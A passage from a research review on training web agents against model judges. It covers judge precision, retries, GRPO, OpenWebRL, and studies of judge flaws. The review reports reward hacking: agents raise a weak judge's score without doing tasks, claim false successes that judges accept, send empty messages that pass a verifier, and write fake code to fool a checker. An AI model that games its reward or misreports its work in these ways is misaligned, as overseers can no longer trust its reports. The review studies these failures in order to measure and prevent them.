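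The judge also overlooked parts of the task. When asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. On a map task, the agent found the driving time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted the time on the screen but ignored the final report.

A test with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. Its precision was 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, and adding the final screenshot raised this to only 64.5%. Accepting failed attempts is especially harmful in filtered imitation, because the agent also learns from the reasoning in those attempts, including its false claims of success.

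One remedy is to tell the judge what a correct result looks like. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had a model explore a recreated site before writing each task. The model also wrote a hint for the judge, hidden from the agent, such as the name of a new file that a repository should contain. This method is harder to use on the live web, where a hint about a price or an available flight may be out of date by the time the agent attempts the task.

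### Human grading on live websites

Xue and colleagues had people grade six agents on Online-Mind2Web's 300 live-web tasks. At least two people graded each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. They included the open-source agent Browser Use, whose developers had reported nearly 90% on WebVoyager. OpenAI had reported a similar figure for Operator.

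These drops reflect both harder tasks and stricter grading, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The search-only agent's fall from 51% to 22% shows that Online-Mind2Web's tasks are harder, and Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google. Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's automatic judge, which often accepted invented answers. Asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as though they were nearby.

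Because human grading is slow, Xue and colleagues also built a new judge, WebJudge. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task. For used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price, these would include the range of years and the sort order.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher, so that it sees important intermediate pages without having to process a hundred screenshots at once.
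3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then gives a verdict of success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because false claims in final answers had misled WebVoyager's judge. This protects it from invented answers but also prevents it from detecting when an agent reaches the right page and then reports the wrong price.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. WebJudge's figure may be somewhat inflated, because Xue and colleagues probably adjusted its prompt to tasks on which they then tested it. The prompt gives Operator's exact mistake on the Mercedes task, choosing 2001 to 2012, as an example of failure. On two other sets of attempts, Rosset and colleagues later measured false positive rates of 22% and 40% for WebJudge,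 lower than those of WebVoyager's judge but still high.

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, with a more general prompt. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Grader | Successes accepted (of 295) | Failures accepted (of 811) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge in AgentRewardBench (GPT-4o) | 245 (83%) | 106 (13%) | 69.8% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 210 (71%) | 75 (9%) | 73.7% |
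| WebJudge with o4-mini | 141 (48%) | 31 (4%) | 82.0% |
| Coded checks | 165 (56%) | 32 (4%) | 83.8% |

WebJudge with o4-mini was about as strict as the coded checks. It accepted fewer than a third as many failures as the GPT-4o judge, but rejected more than half of the successes. The trade-off remained when Rosset and colleagues replaced o4-mini with the newer GPT-5.2. On one of their sets of attempts, the share of failures WebJudge accepted fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 33% to 57%.

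### Why precision matters more than agreement

Agreement counts correct rejections, but filtered imitation uses only the accepted attempts, so precision is the important number. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *T* the judge's recall and *F* its false positive rate. Then

agreement = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F)

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts 85% of the successes:

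| True success | False positive rate | Correct attempts kept | Wrong attempts kept | Agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 85 | 198 | 79% | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 85 | 45 | 94% | 65% |
| 10% | 1% | 85 | 9 | 98% | 90% |
| 75% | 22% | 638 | 55 | 83% | 92% |

At a false positive rate of 22%, more than half of the weaker agent's training data is wrong, compared with less than half of the stronger agent's. A judge that agrees with human labels 94% of the time can have lower precision than one that agrees 83% of the time, if it grades a weaker agent.

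In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge accepted 2 of 27 failures on WorkArena (7%) and 17 of about 296 on WorkArena++ (6%). Its precision was 95% on WorkArena but 63% on WorkArena++, mainly because the agents succeeded on 58% of the WorkArena tasks and only 15% of the harder WorkArena++ tasks. A published precision therefore can't be applied to another agent without adjustment. The GPT-4o judge's overall precision was 70%, but it would fall to about 41% for an agent with a 10% success rate if the judge's overall recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

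Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't necessarily help, because it removes random errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an invented example in which most wrong answers fool the judge 75% of the time. The judge accepts 47% of all wrong answers when asked once, but 60% by majority over many calls, because the answers that usually fool it now almost always do. If 40% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those, precision falls from 56% to 50%.

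Precision is a less complete guide to a judge's usefulness for reinforcement learning methods that compare several attempts at one task. These methods subtract the group's average reward, which cancels a uniform tendency to accept failures. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), if the judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded, the training signal is proportional to T − F, the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. But AgentRewardBench's examples suggest that errors also depend on what the agent writes, and an agent can learn to write more of the text that misleads the judge.

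Experiments in coding suggest that high recall isn't enough for this kind of training either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained the same model once with a 4-billion-parameter judge and once with a 30-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge had high recall but lower precision, and the model trained with it peaked at 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the model trained with the larger judge. With one run per judge, this doesn't prove that precision caused the difference, and the paper explicitly does not conclude that wrong acceptances are worse than wrong rejections.

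### What an acceptance rate can't reveal

Researchers always know how many attempts the judge accepted. This acceptance rate is

A = pT + (1 − p)F

and many combinations of agent and judge give the same value. In OpenWebVoyager's first round, GPT-4o accepted 10.4% of first attempts. Suppose its recall was 85%. The agent might have succeeded 5% of the time, with the judge accepting 6.5% of failures, and the precision would be 41%. Or it might have succeeded 12% of the time, with the judge accepting 0.2% of failures, and the precision would be 98%. The training log would look the same in both cases.

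Solving the equation for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

p = (A − F) / (T − F)

Researchers can estimate *T* and *F* by having people grade a sample of attempts. But when the agent rarely succeeds, small errors in *F* greatly change the estimated precision. If the judge accepted 3 of 100 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for *F* would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With OpenWebVoyager's acceptance rate and a recall of 85%, precision could then be anywhere from 20% to 95%. Having people grade the accepted attempts is much more efficient, because the share of those that succeeded is the precision.

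### Retrying until the judge accepts

Retries like OpenWebVoyager's give the judge extra chances to accept a failure. At a false positive rate of 10%, the chance that it accepts at least one of five attempts at an impossible task is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

This assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the judge may give the same verdict every time, and the true figure could be between 10% and 41%.

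Retries also change which tasks remain. Suppose that half of 100 tasks are impossible and the agent has a 40% chance of completing each of the others. The judge accepts 85% of successes and 10% of failures. On the first try, it accepts 25 attempts, of which 17 are correct. By the fifth try, most of the possible tasks already have an accepted attempt, so most of the remaining tasks are impossible. On that try, the judge accepts about six attempts, of which about two are correct. Five tries yield more than twice as many correct examples as one, but precision falls from 68% to 59%.

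OpenWebVoyager's results show signs of the same process. In the first round, GPT-4o accepted about 10% of first and second attempts but only about 5% of fourth and fifth attempts, so its false positive rate on the remaining tasks can't have been much above 5%, half the rate in the example. But even a rate of 4% would make most of those late acceptances wrong. He et al. could have tested this by having people grade the 35 or so attempts that GPT-4o accepted on the last two tries.

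Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied retries in programming, where they could measure the errors. Models wrote solutions until one passed a short set of tests, and a much longer set then showed whether it was correct. Weaker models were more likely to produce wrong solutions that passed the short tests. When a wrong solution was penalized, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero, even if tries were free. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training data selected in this way has the same problem.

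### What wrong rejections cost

When a judge wrongly rejects a successful attempt, researchers can often compensate by running more attempts. The main drawback is that strict judges tend to remove successes on hard tasks.

This happens even if the judge is equally strict with every task. Suppose a judge accepts 48% of successes, as WebJudge with o4-mini does, and never accepts a failure. If the agent has an 80% chance of completing an easy task, five tries yield an accepted success 91% of the time, compared with almost 100% under a perfect judge. If it has a 10% chance of completing a hard task, the figures are 22% and 41%. The strict judge therefore loses almost half of the hard tasks that a perfect judge would keep, but less than a tenth of the easy ones.

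Judges also miss a larger share of the successes on complicated tasks. The harder WorkArena++ accounted for 52 of the 89 successes on the two ServiceNow test sets, or 58%. It accounted for 45% of the successes that the GPT-4o judge accepted, and 31% of those that WebJudge with o4-mini accepted, because WebJudge recognised only 9 of the 52. An agent trained on WebJudge's selection would practise fewer of the long tasks that it most needs to learn, and its training data would not show that it had completed the others.

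Wrong rejections can also remove a task from reinforcement learning, because if the judge rejects every attempt, there are no accepted attempts to compare with the rejected ones. In *TinyV* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, the usual answer checker rejected every attempt on more problems than a language model did, particularly early in training.

### Testing with the training judge

A judge that both selects the training data and grades the final test, as GPT-4o does in OpenWebVoyager, can produce a false gain. Suppose an agent truly completes 20% of tasks both before and after training, and the judge accepts 85% of those successes. If training makes the agent's wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 10% of failures instead of 5%, the test score rises from 21% to 25%, and the test can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

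Stroebl and colleagues could see the errors in their programming experiments only because they had the longer tests. If they had also used the short tests for the final grading, they would have counted every wrong solution that passed as correct. A web agent's final test likewise needs a standard independent of the model that graded its training attempts.

Using a different model to judge the test than the one used in training helps if the two make different errors. But if both judges read the agent's reasoning, they may accept the same false claim, and judges built on different models can misinterpret a task in the same way. Having people grade a sample is better, and it is affordable for a test of a few hundred tasks.

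Coded checks on recreated websites are also independent of the training judge, but they too can produce false gains. An agent that learns to answer "Acadia National Park" instead of writing a full sentence will score higher on WebArena without getting better at finding the answer.

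## 2026: reinforcement learning on live websites and the exploitation of weak judges

Under filtered imitation, researchers discard every attempt the judge rejects, which is most of a weak agent's attempts. In 2026, they began to train live-web agents on rejected attempts too. These agents improved more than OpenWebVoyager's or PAE's had, but such training also gives an agent more opportunity to exploit a weak judge.

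### Learning from failures

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for training language models on mathematics. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the judge scores each attempt. The training software then gives attempt *i* an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, training makes the reasoning and actions in that attempt more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely.

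Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and the judge accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the two accepted attempts have the same total weight as the six rejected ones.

| Attempts accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
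|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A lone success counts seven times as much as one success among seven. Filtered imitation gives both the same weight.

If the judge accepts all eight attempts or none, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from eight attempts on a live website. This happens 43% of the time when the agent succeeds on one attempt in ten, 92% of the time when it succeeds on one in a hundred, and less than 1% of the time when it succeeds on half. With GRPO, the agent therefore learns mostly from tasks it can sometimes do, and GRPO needs a warm start for the same reason that filtered imitation does.

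The advantage still applies to a whole attempt, so training discourages the good steps in a failed attempt along with the bad ones. Over many groups, the error partly averages out because good steps appear more often in successful attempts.

### WebGym: far more tasks, the same objective

*WebGym*, from January 2026, kept the old objective. The paper describes its training as reinforcement learning, but the method makes no comparisons within groups and failed attempts have no effect, so it is equivalent to filtered imitation, as the paper acknowledges. Its main change was to the supply of tasks.

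The researchers merged ten existing collections into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. Most of the tasks came from the task proposers of InSTA and PAE. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric, a list of facts that a successful attempt must establish. The researchers used the number of facts to measure difficulty. GPT-4o then split some hard tasks into easier ones. One task is to find an upcoming concert by a prize winner of the Chopin piano competition, with details of the pianist, the prize and the venue. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, and leaving out one or two groups produced five easier tasks.

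GPT-4o also judged the attempts. It picked out the relevant screenshots and checked each fact separately, and an attempt passed only if every fact held. On 80 attempts that people had graded, this rubric raised GPT-4o's precision and lowered its recall, which is a good trade-off for filtered imitation.

The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that was absent from training. The 95% confidence interval for this gain, calculated with Miller's formula, is 12.9 to 20.5 points. GPT-4o scored 27.1% when used as the agent. The 42.9% is the trained agent's highest test score during training, so it slightly overstates its performance. The test also used the same kind of GPT-4o grading as the training.

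Several of the experiments show what a larger pool of tasks contributes:

- Removing half of the subject areas lowered the best score from 34.5% to 31.0%, although about 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only 36,000 attempts.
- When the researchers mostly chose medium and hard tasks, the score began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. The pool has relatively few such tasks, so the agent kept repeating them. Drawing tasks at random raised the best score to 38.2%.
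- Lowering the step limits by a third, to between 10 and 30 steps depending on difficulty, raised it to 42.9%. The researchers suggest that tighter limits exclude successes that come only after long, unproductive wandering.

The researchers also excluded any step that left the page looking exactly the same, even if the attempt succeeded. This is a simple way to avoid rewarding useless clicks.

### How OpenWebRL trains its agent

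OpenWebRL, from June 2026, applied GRPO itself to live websites. Yang and colleagues began with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. At each step, the model received the latest screenshot, the page's address and a short message about the effect of its last action. For example, the message might indicate that a scroll had not moved the page, or that a text box contained something other than what the model had typed. The model also kept all its earlier reasoning.

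For the warm start, Qwen3-VL-235B, a model about 60 times larger, made four attempts at each of 15,601 tasks from WebGym, and GPT-4.1 judged each attempt. Yang and colleagues kept only the attempts GPT-4.1 accepted, chose the shortest for each task and limited the number per website. This left 412 demonstrations on 70 sites.

The agent then practised on about 2,200 other WebGym tasks, after the researchers removed any that overlapped with the test sets. Each iteration used 48 groups of five attempts. The agent trained for 90 iterations with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 more with a limit of 30, making about 54,000 attempts in total.

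GPT-4.1 judged each finished attempt using the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots and the list of actions with their results. It could accept a claim that didn't appear in the screenshots, but only if the claim was consistent with the screenshots and the actions. The reward was 1 if GPT-4.1 accepted the attempt, −1 if the attempt ended in repeated formatting errors, and 0 otherwise. When the judge or the browser software failed, the researchers could exclude the attempt from training.

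Training discarded groups whose five rewards were all the same and replaced them with new ones. The 140 iterations needed 33,600 usable attempts, so if the figure of 54,000 covers both stages, about 38% of the attempts went unused. If it covers only the first stage, about 60% of those attempts did. Discarding these groups is partly useful on the live web, because a website that blocks the agent usually produces five zeros, and the agent learns nothing false from them.

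For each token the agent wrote, training maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A )

where A is the attempt's advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the current agent divided by its probability under the agent that made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a good attempt has become 28% more likely, or one from a bad attempt 20% less likely, that attempt stops pushing it further. The limit applies only within an iteration. Unlike WebRL, OpenWebRL has no penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the agent, so the small changes can add up.

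### Before and after

| Agent | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300) | DeepShop (150) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After the warm start | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the demonstrator | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The gains from reinforcement learning are well outside sampling error on all three test sets. On DeepShop, the smallest set, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 26 points. Doubling the model's size to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference, with the larger version reaching 68.7%.

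The small agent's average was also 6.1 points higher than that of the model that had demonstrated the tasks, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11. Imitating 412 demonstrations would be unlikely to produce this alone, so practice must have added something. This is much better evidence that agents can learn from their own attempts than OpenWebVoyager's results, where the agent stayed far below GPT-4o. But the larger model had no practice on these tasks, and it might have gained as much from the same training.

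GPT-4o graded attempts on WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini graded those on Online-Mind2Web, so the judge that assigned the training rewards did not grade these tests. All three models come from OpenAI, though, and may share some errors. The paper's only human check of attempts covers 100 failures. About 9% of these were due to unclear tasks or, less often, to a judge rejecting a correct attempt. Nobody checked the accepted attempts in the same way, although a lenient judge's errors would be among them.

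With four tries per task, the agent succeeded at least once on more than 90% of the tasks. Some of that success comes from real variety in its approaches, but four tries also give the grader four chances to mark a failure as a success.

### Fewer steps, longer reasoning

On Online-Mind2Web, the agent's average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over the first 80 iterations. OpenWebVoyager's attempts had also become shorter, partly because the agent gave up sooner on tasks it was failing. There is less reason to suspect early quitting here, because the success rate rose by 20 points on the same test set. The step limit also directly rewarded shorter attempts, since in the first stage an attempt that needed a sixteenth step received no reward.

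Meanwhile, each step contained more reasoning. Yang and colleagues searched the agent's text for phrases typical of particular kinds of reasoning. They found that it summarised its earlier efforts in 21.4% of steps, up from 14.5%, and discussed obstacles such as blocked pages in 23.7%, up from 14.2%. These passages also became more than 50% longer, while steps without such phrases grew only slightly. The agent also checked the user's requirements individually more often.

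AgentRewardBench had shown that judges readily accept an agent's account of its own progress. This agent was probably not learning to write text that persuades the judge, though, because the judge was given its actions and final answer but not its reasoning. The longer reasoning could affect the reward only by changing what the agent did or answered. The agent could still have persuaded the judge through its final answer.

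### Which choices mattered

Yang and colleagues repeated the training, changing one part at a time. Some of the resulting differences were large, but the small ones mean little because they generally ran each version only once.

Removing the agent's record of its earlier reasoning lowered scores the most, by 14.6 points on WebVoyager, 23.7 on Online-Mind2Web and 8.6 on DeepShop. Removing the messages about the effects of actions lowered them by 5 to 8 points on each. Showing the agent two screenshots instead of one did not help overall and raised computing time from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. A fixed limit of 10 steps was clearly too short for the harder test sets.

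More demonstrations did not help either. An agent that began with 1,900 less carefully selected demonstrations started well but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the agent that began with 412. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy imitation makes an agent less able to change through practice. Skipping the warm start was worse. Reinforcement learning raised the untrained model's score on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the warm-started agent.

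Another experiment varied how many times the agent trained on each batch of attempts before collecting new ones. Two passes worked best. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the test score peaked early and then declined. Yang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation on attempts that no longer matched the agent's current behaviour. The agent more likely learned details of the practice tasks that were useless elsewhere than ways to fool the judge. GPT-4.1 also graded the tests used to follow progress during training, so if the agent had merely learned what GPT-4.1 accepts, those test scores should have stayed high too.

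The comparison with filtered imitation is the most surprising. Starting from the same warm-started agent, Yang and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO and another only on accepted attempts. GRPO's test score rose above 50%, while filtered imitation's fell steadily and ended below 30%. (These scores are lower than those in the table because the researchers ran the tests without the paid browser service.)

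Yet WebGym's agent gained 16.7 points with filtered imitation, the same objective that failed in OpenWebRL. The number of tasks may explain the difference. OpenWebRL's agent made 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, or about 25 per task, whereas most of WebGym's attempts were at tasks its agent had never seen. WebGym's score also began to fall when the agent repeated a small set of hard tasks. Filtered imitation keeps reinforcing what already works on the training tasks, while GRPO stops learning from a task once the agent always completes it. This can't be the full explanation, because OpenWebRL's filtered version also lacked the rule that discards uninformative groups. The comparison is also weak evidence because each version was run only once.

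### Three judges for the same agent

GPT-4.1's verdicts cost about $545 per run, so Yang and colleagues also trained a cheaper judge. They had GPT-4.1 grade 12,500 attempts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce its explanations and verdicts. They then compared three judges for use in training: GPT-4.1, this distilled copy, and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model not trained as a judge.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher training rewards than with the other two judges, but its test score was substantially lower. This is reward hacking, because the agent had found ways to raise the judge's score without doing the tasks better. Yang and colleagues don't describe how it did this. Training rewards alone would have made this run look like the best of the three, and the problem showed only because a different model graded the test.

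The distilled judge worked about as well as GPT-4.1. The agent trained with it averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although it scored about five points lower on WebVoyager and five points higher on DeepShop.

On 500 new attempts, the distilled judge had an accuracy of 89.8%, higher than GPT-4o or WebJudge's 7-billion-parameter version. But accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4.1, the model the judge was distilled from, rather than with people. A judge that was right where GPT-4.1 was wrong would therefore be marked wrong.

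The distilled judge had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 72.5% against human labels on AgentRewardBench. That is about the same as WebJudge with GPT-4o and implies a false positive rate of about 10%. Yang and colleagues regard this result as a lower bound on the judge's quality, because the benchmark's attempts lack the messages about the effects of actions that the judge had learned to use.

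A judge with a 10% false positive rate could train such a good agent partly because the agent already completed about half of the test tasks before reinforcement learning began. At that success rate, the judge's precision would be 88%, compared with 45% for an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts, like OpenWebVoyager's.

The reason Qwen3-VL-8B failed as a judge is less clear. PAE's agent had improved with a judge of similar size, Qwen2-VL-7B, and Claude's grading confirmed the gain. PAE used filtered imitation, a weaker agent and a stricter prompt that told the judge to reject any claim the screenshots didn't support, and any of these could have prevented the same failure.

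Researchers have seen the same failure outside the web:

- Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built tasks in a simulated smartphone, with a verifier that combined exact checks and a model judge for free text. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to send messages with no useful content that the model judge nevertheless accepted. This happened on search tasks, where the final message was the only action the verifier checked. An additional check on the style of the message stopped it.
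- Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model deciding whether it had succeeded. The judge's reward rose during training in an experiment with five runs, but the robot never completed the task.

The finished Gaia2 verifier had a precision of 99% on 450 hand-labelled attempts, compared with 53% for a model judge alone. However, the agents that made those attempts had not been trained against the verifier, so the result can't rule out flaws that only a trained agent would find.

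None of this shows how much worse agents perform when trained with an imperfect judge instead of a correct reward, because live websites have no correct reward. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on desktop software, where coded checks exist. They trained two agents on three groups of tasks with GRPO, changing only the source of the reward. On new tasks graded by coded checks, agents trained with those checks averaged 26.5%. Agents trained with two existing model judges averaged 24.8% and 24.1%, and those trained with SeekJudge, a new judge designed to find the decisive screenshot, averaged 29.8%. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.2 points. Training with a reasonable model judge therefore lowered scores only slightly here, and training with SeekJudge gave better results than training with the coded checks, even though coded checks also graded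 the new tasks. But each group had at most 24 training tasks, so the agents may have learned the peculiarities of the checks.

### Random and systematic errors

The harm from a judge's errors depends heavily on whether the agent can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a judge might accept some wrong answers by chance. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the task or the answer, such as the wording. An agent can learn to cause errors of this kind by changing its wording, but it has no control over random ones.

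Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task that code can check perfectly, and then added errors to the checker. The outcomes fell into three groups:

- Delay. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. The same happened when the checker wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, because the models simply stopped using it.
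- Plateau. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from.
- Collapse. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word associated with programming, one model began to write imitation program code and make up its output. Its success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

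With a more neutral word, success merely levelled off, at 64.3%. That word fitted naturally at the start of a correct solution, so the models could earn the reward and still do the sum. The programming word led them to a method that gave wrong answers, and training then made the correct method less likely.

The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer caused collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. Collapse could also occur when the false positive rate started very low.

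*Checking the Checkers* reviewed 58 studies in October 2026 and found the same pattern in most of them. In one, a model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But judges with systematic flaws have led models to produce almost nothing but empty phrases. The review also warns that a judge's error rate can change as the model it grades improves. In one study, a judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

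This evidence has limits when applied to web agents. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review states that no training studies of judges for agents exist, which overlooks OpenWebRL's comparison, but there are very few. However, the judges' errors in AgentRewardBench, such as accepting an agent's false claims, do look systematic.

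### Why reinforcement learning presses harder on a judge's errors

If the judge accepts a share A of all attempts and the agent learns to imitate the accepted ones exactly, one round of filtering can multiply the frequency of any behaviour by at most 1/A. Suppose the judge accepts half of all attempts, and 1% of attempts use a trick that always fools it. After one round, at most 2% will use the trick. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new agent from the old one is at most log(1/A), which is 0.69 in this example.

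Further rounds of filtering compound the effect, but OpenWebVoyager had only three. OpenWebRL had 140 iterations, each with new attempts by the latest agent, so anything that fooled the judge in one iteration could appear more often in the next. A trick that became 5% more common with each iteration would grow from 0.1% of attempts to about 8% after 90.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against one reward model and measured true quality with a second, "gold-standard" model. As a model diverged further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Relative to divergence, reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised more slowly than picking the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning is therefore no more harmful for a given amount of change, but it usually changes a model much more. Penalising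 divergence did not give a better gold score at the same divergence.

A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), found that true performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Beyond K = log M, moving further from the starting point no longer helps. Because of the logarithm, doubling the training data extends this limit by only about 0.69. The formula applies to reward models that learn from comparisons between answers, and nobody has tested it on judges of web tasks. It does suggest that a modest improvement in a judge won't make it safe to train against for much longer.

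GRPO's weighting adds to the pressure to exploit a weak judge. Suppose an agent can't do a task, and the judge wrongly accepts one of its five attempts. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.0, and the other four get −0.5 each. Training then strongly reinforces the wrongly accepted attempt and discourages the four that the judge rightly rejected, including any in which the agent admitted that it found nothing. Filtered imitation would give the wrongly accepted attempt the same weight as any other accepted attempt and ignore the other four.

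Discarding groups with identical rewards also means that, on impossible tasks, the only groups kept are those in which the judge made an error. A perfect judge would mark all five attempts in each group as failures, so every group would be discarded. If the judge accepts 5% of failures, and its errors are independent, 23% of these groups are kept, and every success recorded in them is false.

However, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any leniency that applies equally to every attempt in the group, whereas filtered imitation would train on the attempts wrongly accepted. The same heavy weight on rare successes also probably helped the agent learn hard tasks when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

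### Predicting which flaws an agent will find

A judge may have many flaws that an agent never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can predict the first one an agent will exploit. (This is not the Lyu of DeepShop.) They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = N · p · F

where N is the number of answers in each update, p is the share of answers that contain the flaw before training starts, and F is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the number of false rewards that the flaw earns per update at the start.

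Researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges, using 14 known kinds of empty answer. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited its judge, it began with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The flaw with the highest false positive rate came first in only six of those runs. A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in one.

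The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. It solved few of these legitimately, so a wrongly accepted attempt was often the only one in its group counted as a success, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

The model produced empty answers by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 samples, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier fine-tuning data. Without this step, the model exploited nothing in 300 updates. In some runs, planted answers made up only 3% to 4% of the data. OpenWebVoyager's unfiltered demonstrations could have had a similar effect, because they showed the agent how to finish with a wrong answer.

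Web agents may not need any planting, because even before reinforcement learning they make plausible claims that no page supports, which are their equivalent of an empty answer. If 5% of an agent's attempts end this way and the judge accepts a fifth of them, the exposure is 2.4 at OpenWebRL's 240 attempts per iteration. In the main mathematics experiments, every flaw that the model exploited had an exposure of at least 1.92. That threshold may be quite different for web agents, but researchers could easily measure the exposure by having people grade a sample of the warm-started agent's attempts before training begins.

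Repairing flaws one at a time may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a model had exploited and trained the model again, it exploited another flaw only 10 or 20 updates later than it had exploited the first.

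## 2026: judges built to catch false successes

Building a stricter judge from the start may work better than repairing an existing judge's flaws one at a time. Most earlier judges of web tasks looked at a selection of screenshots and gave one verdict on the whole attempt. From late 2025, researchers built judges that check each requirement separately, grade individual steps, or inspect the application themselves. These judges accept fewer failed attempts, but some also reject many successful ones, and few have been used to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

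### How the Universal Verifier grades an attempt

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft released the Universal Verifier, a judge that consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The code calls an ordinary multimodal model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, many times for each attempt:

1. The model reads the task, but not the attempt, and writes separate criteria worth a number of points each. In an early version, a single call wrote the criteria and scored the attempt, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
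2. It scores the attempt from the text record of the agent's actions alone.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the few best screenshots for each.
4. It notes what those screenshots show, drops criteria that turn out not to apply, and corrects any assumptions that the pages contradict.
5. It scores the attempt again, this time with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A claim that passes only the first scoring may be an invention.
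6. It looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

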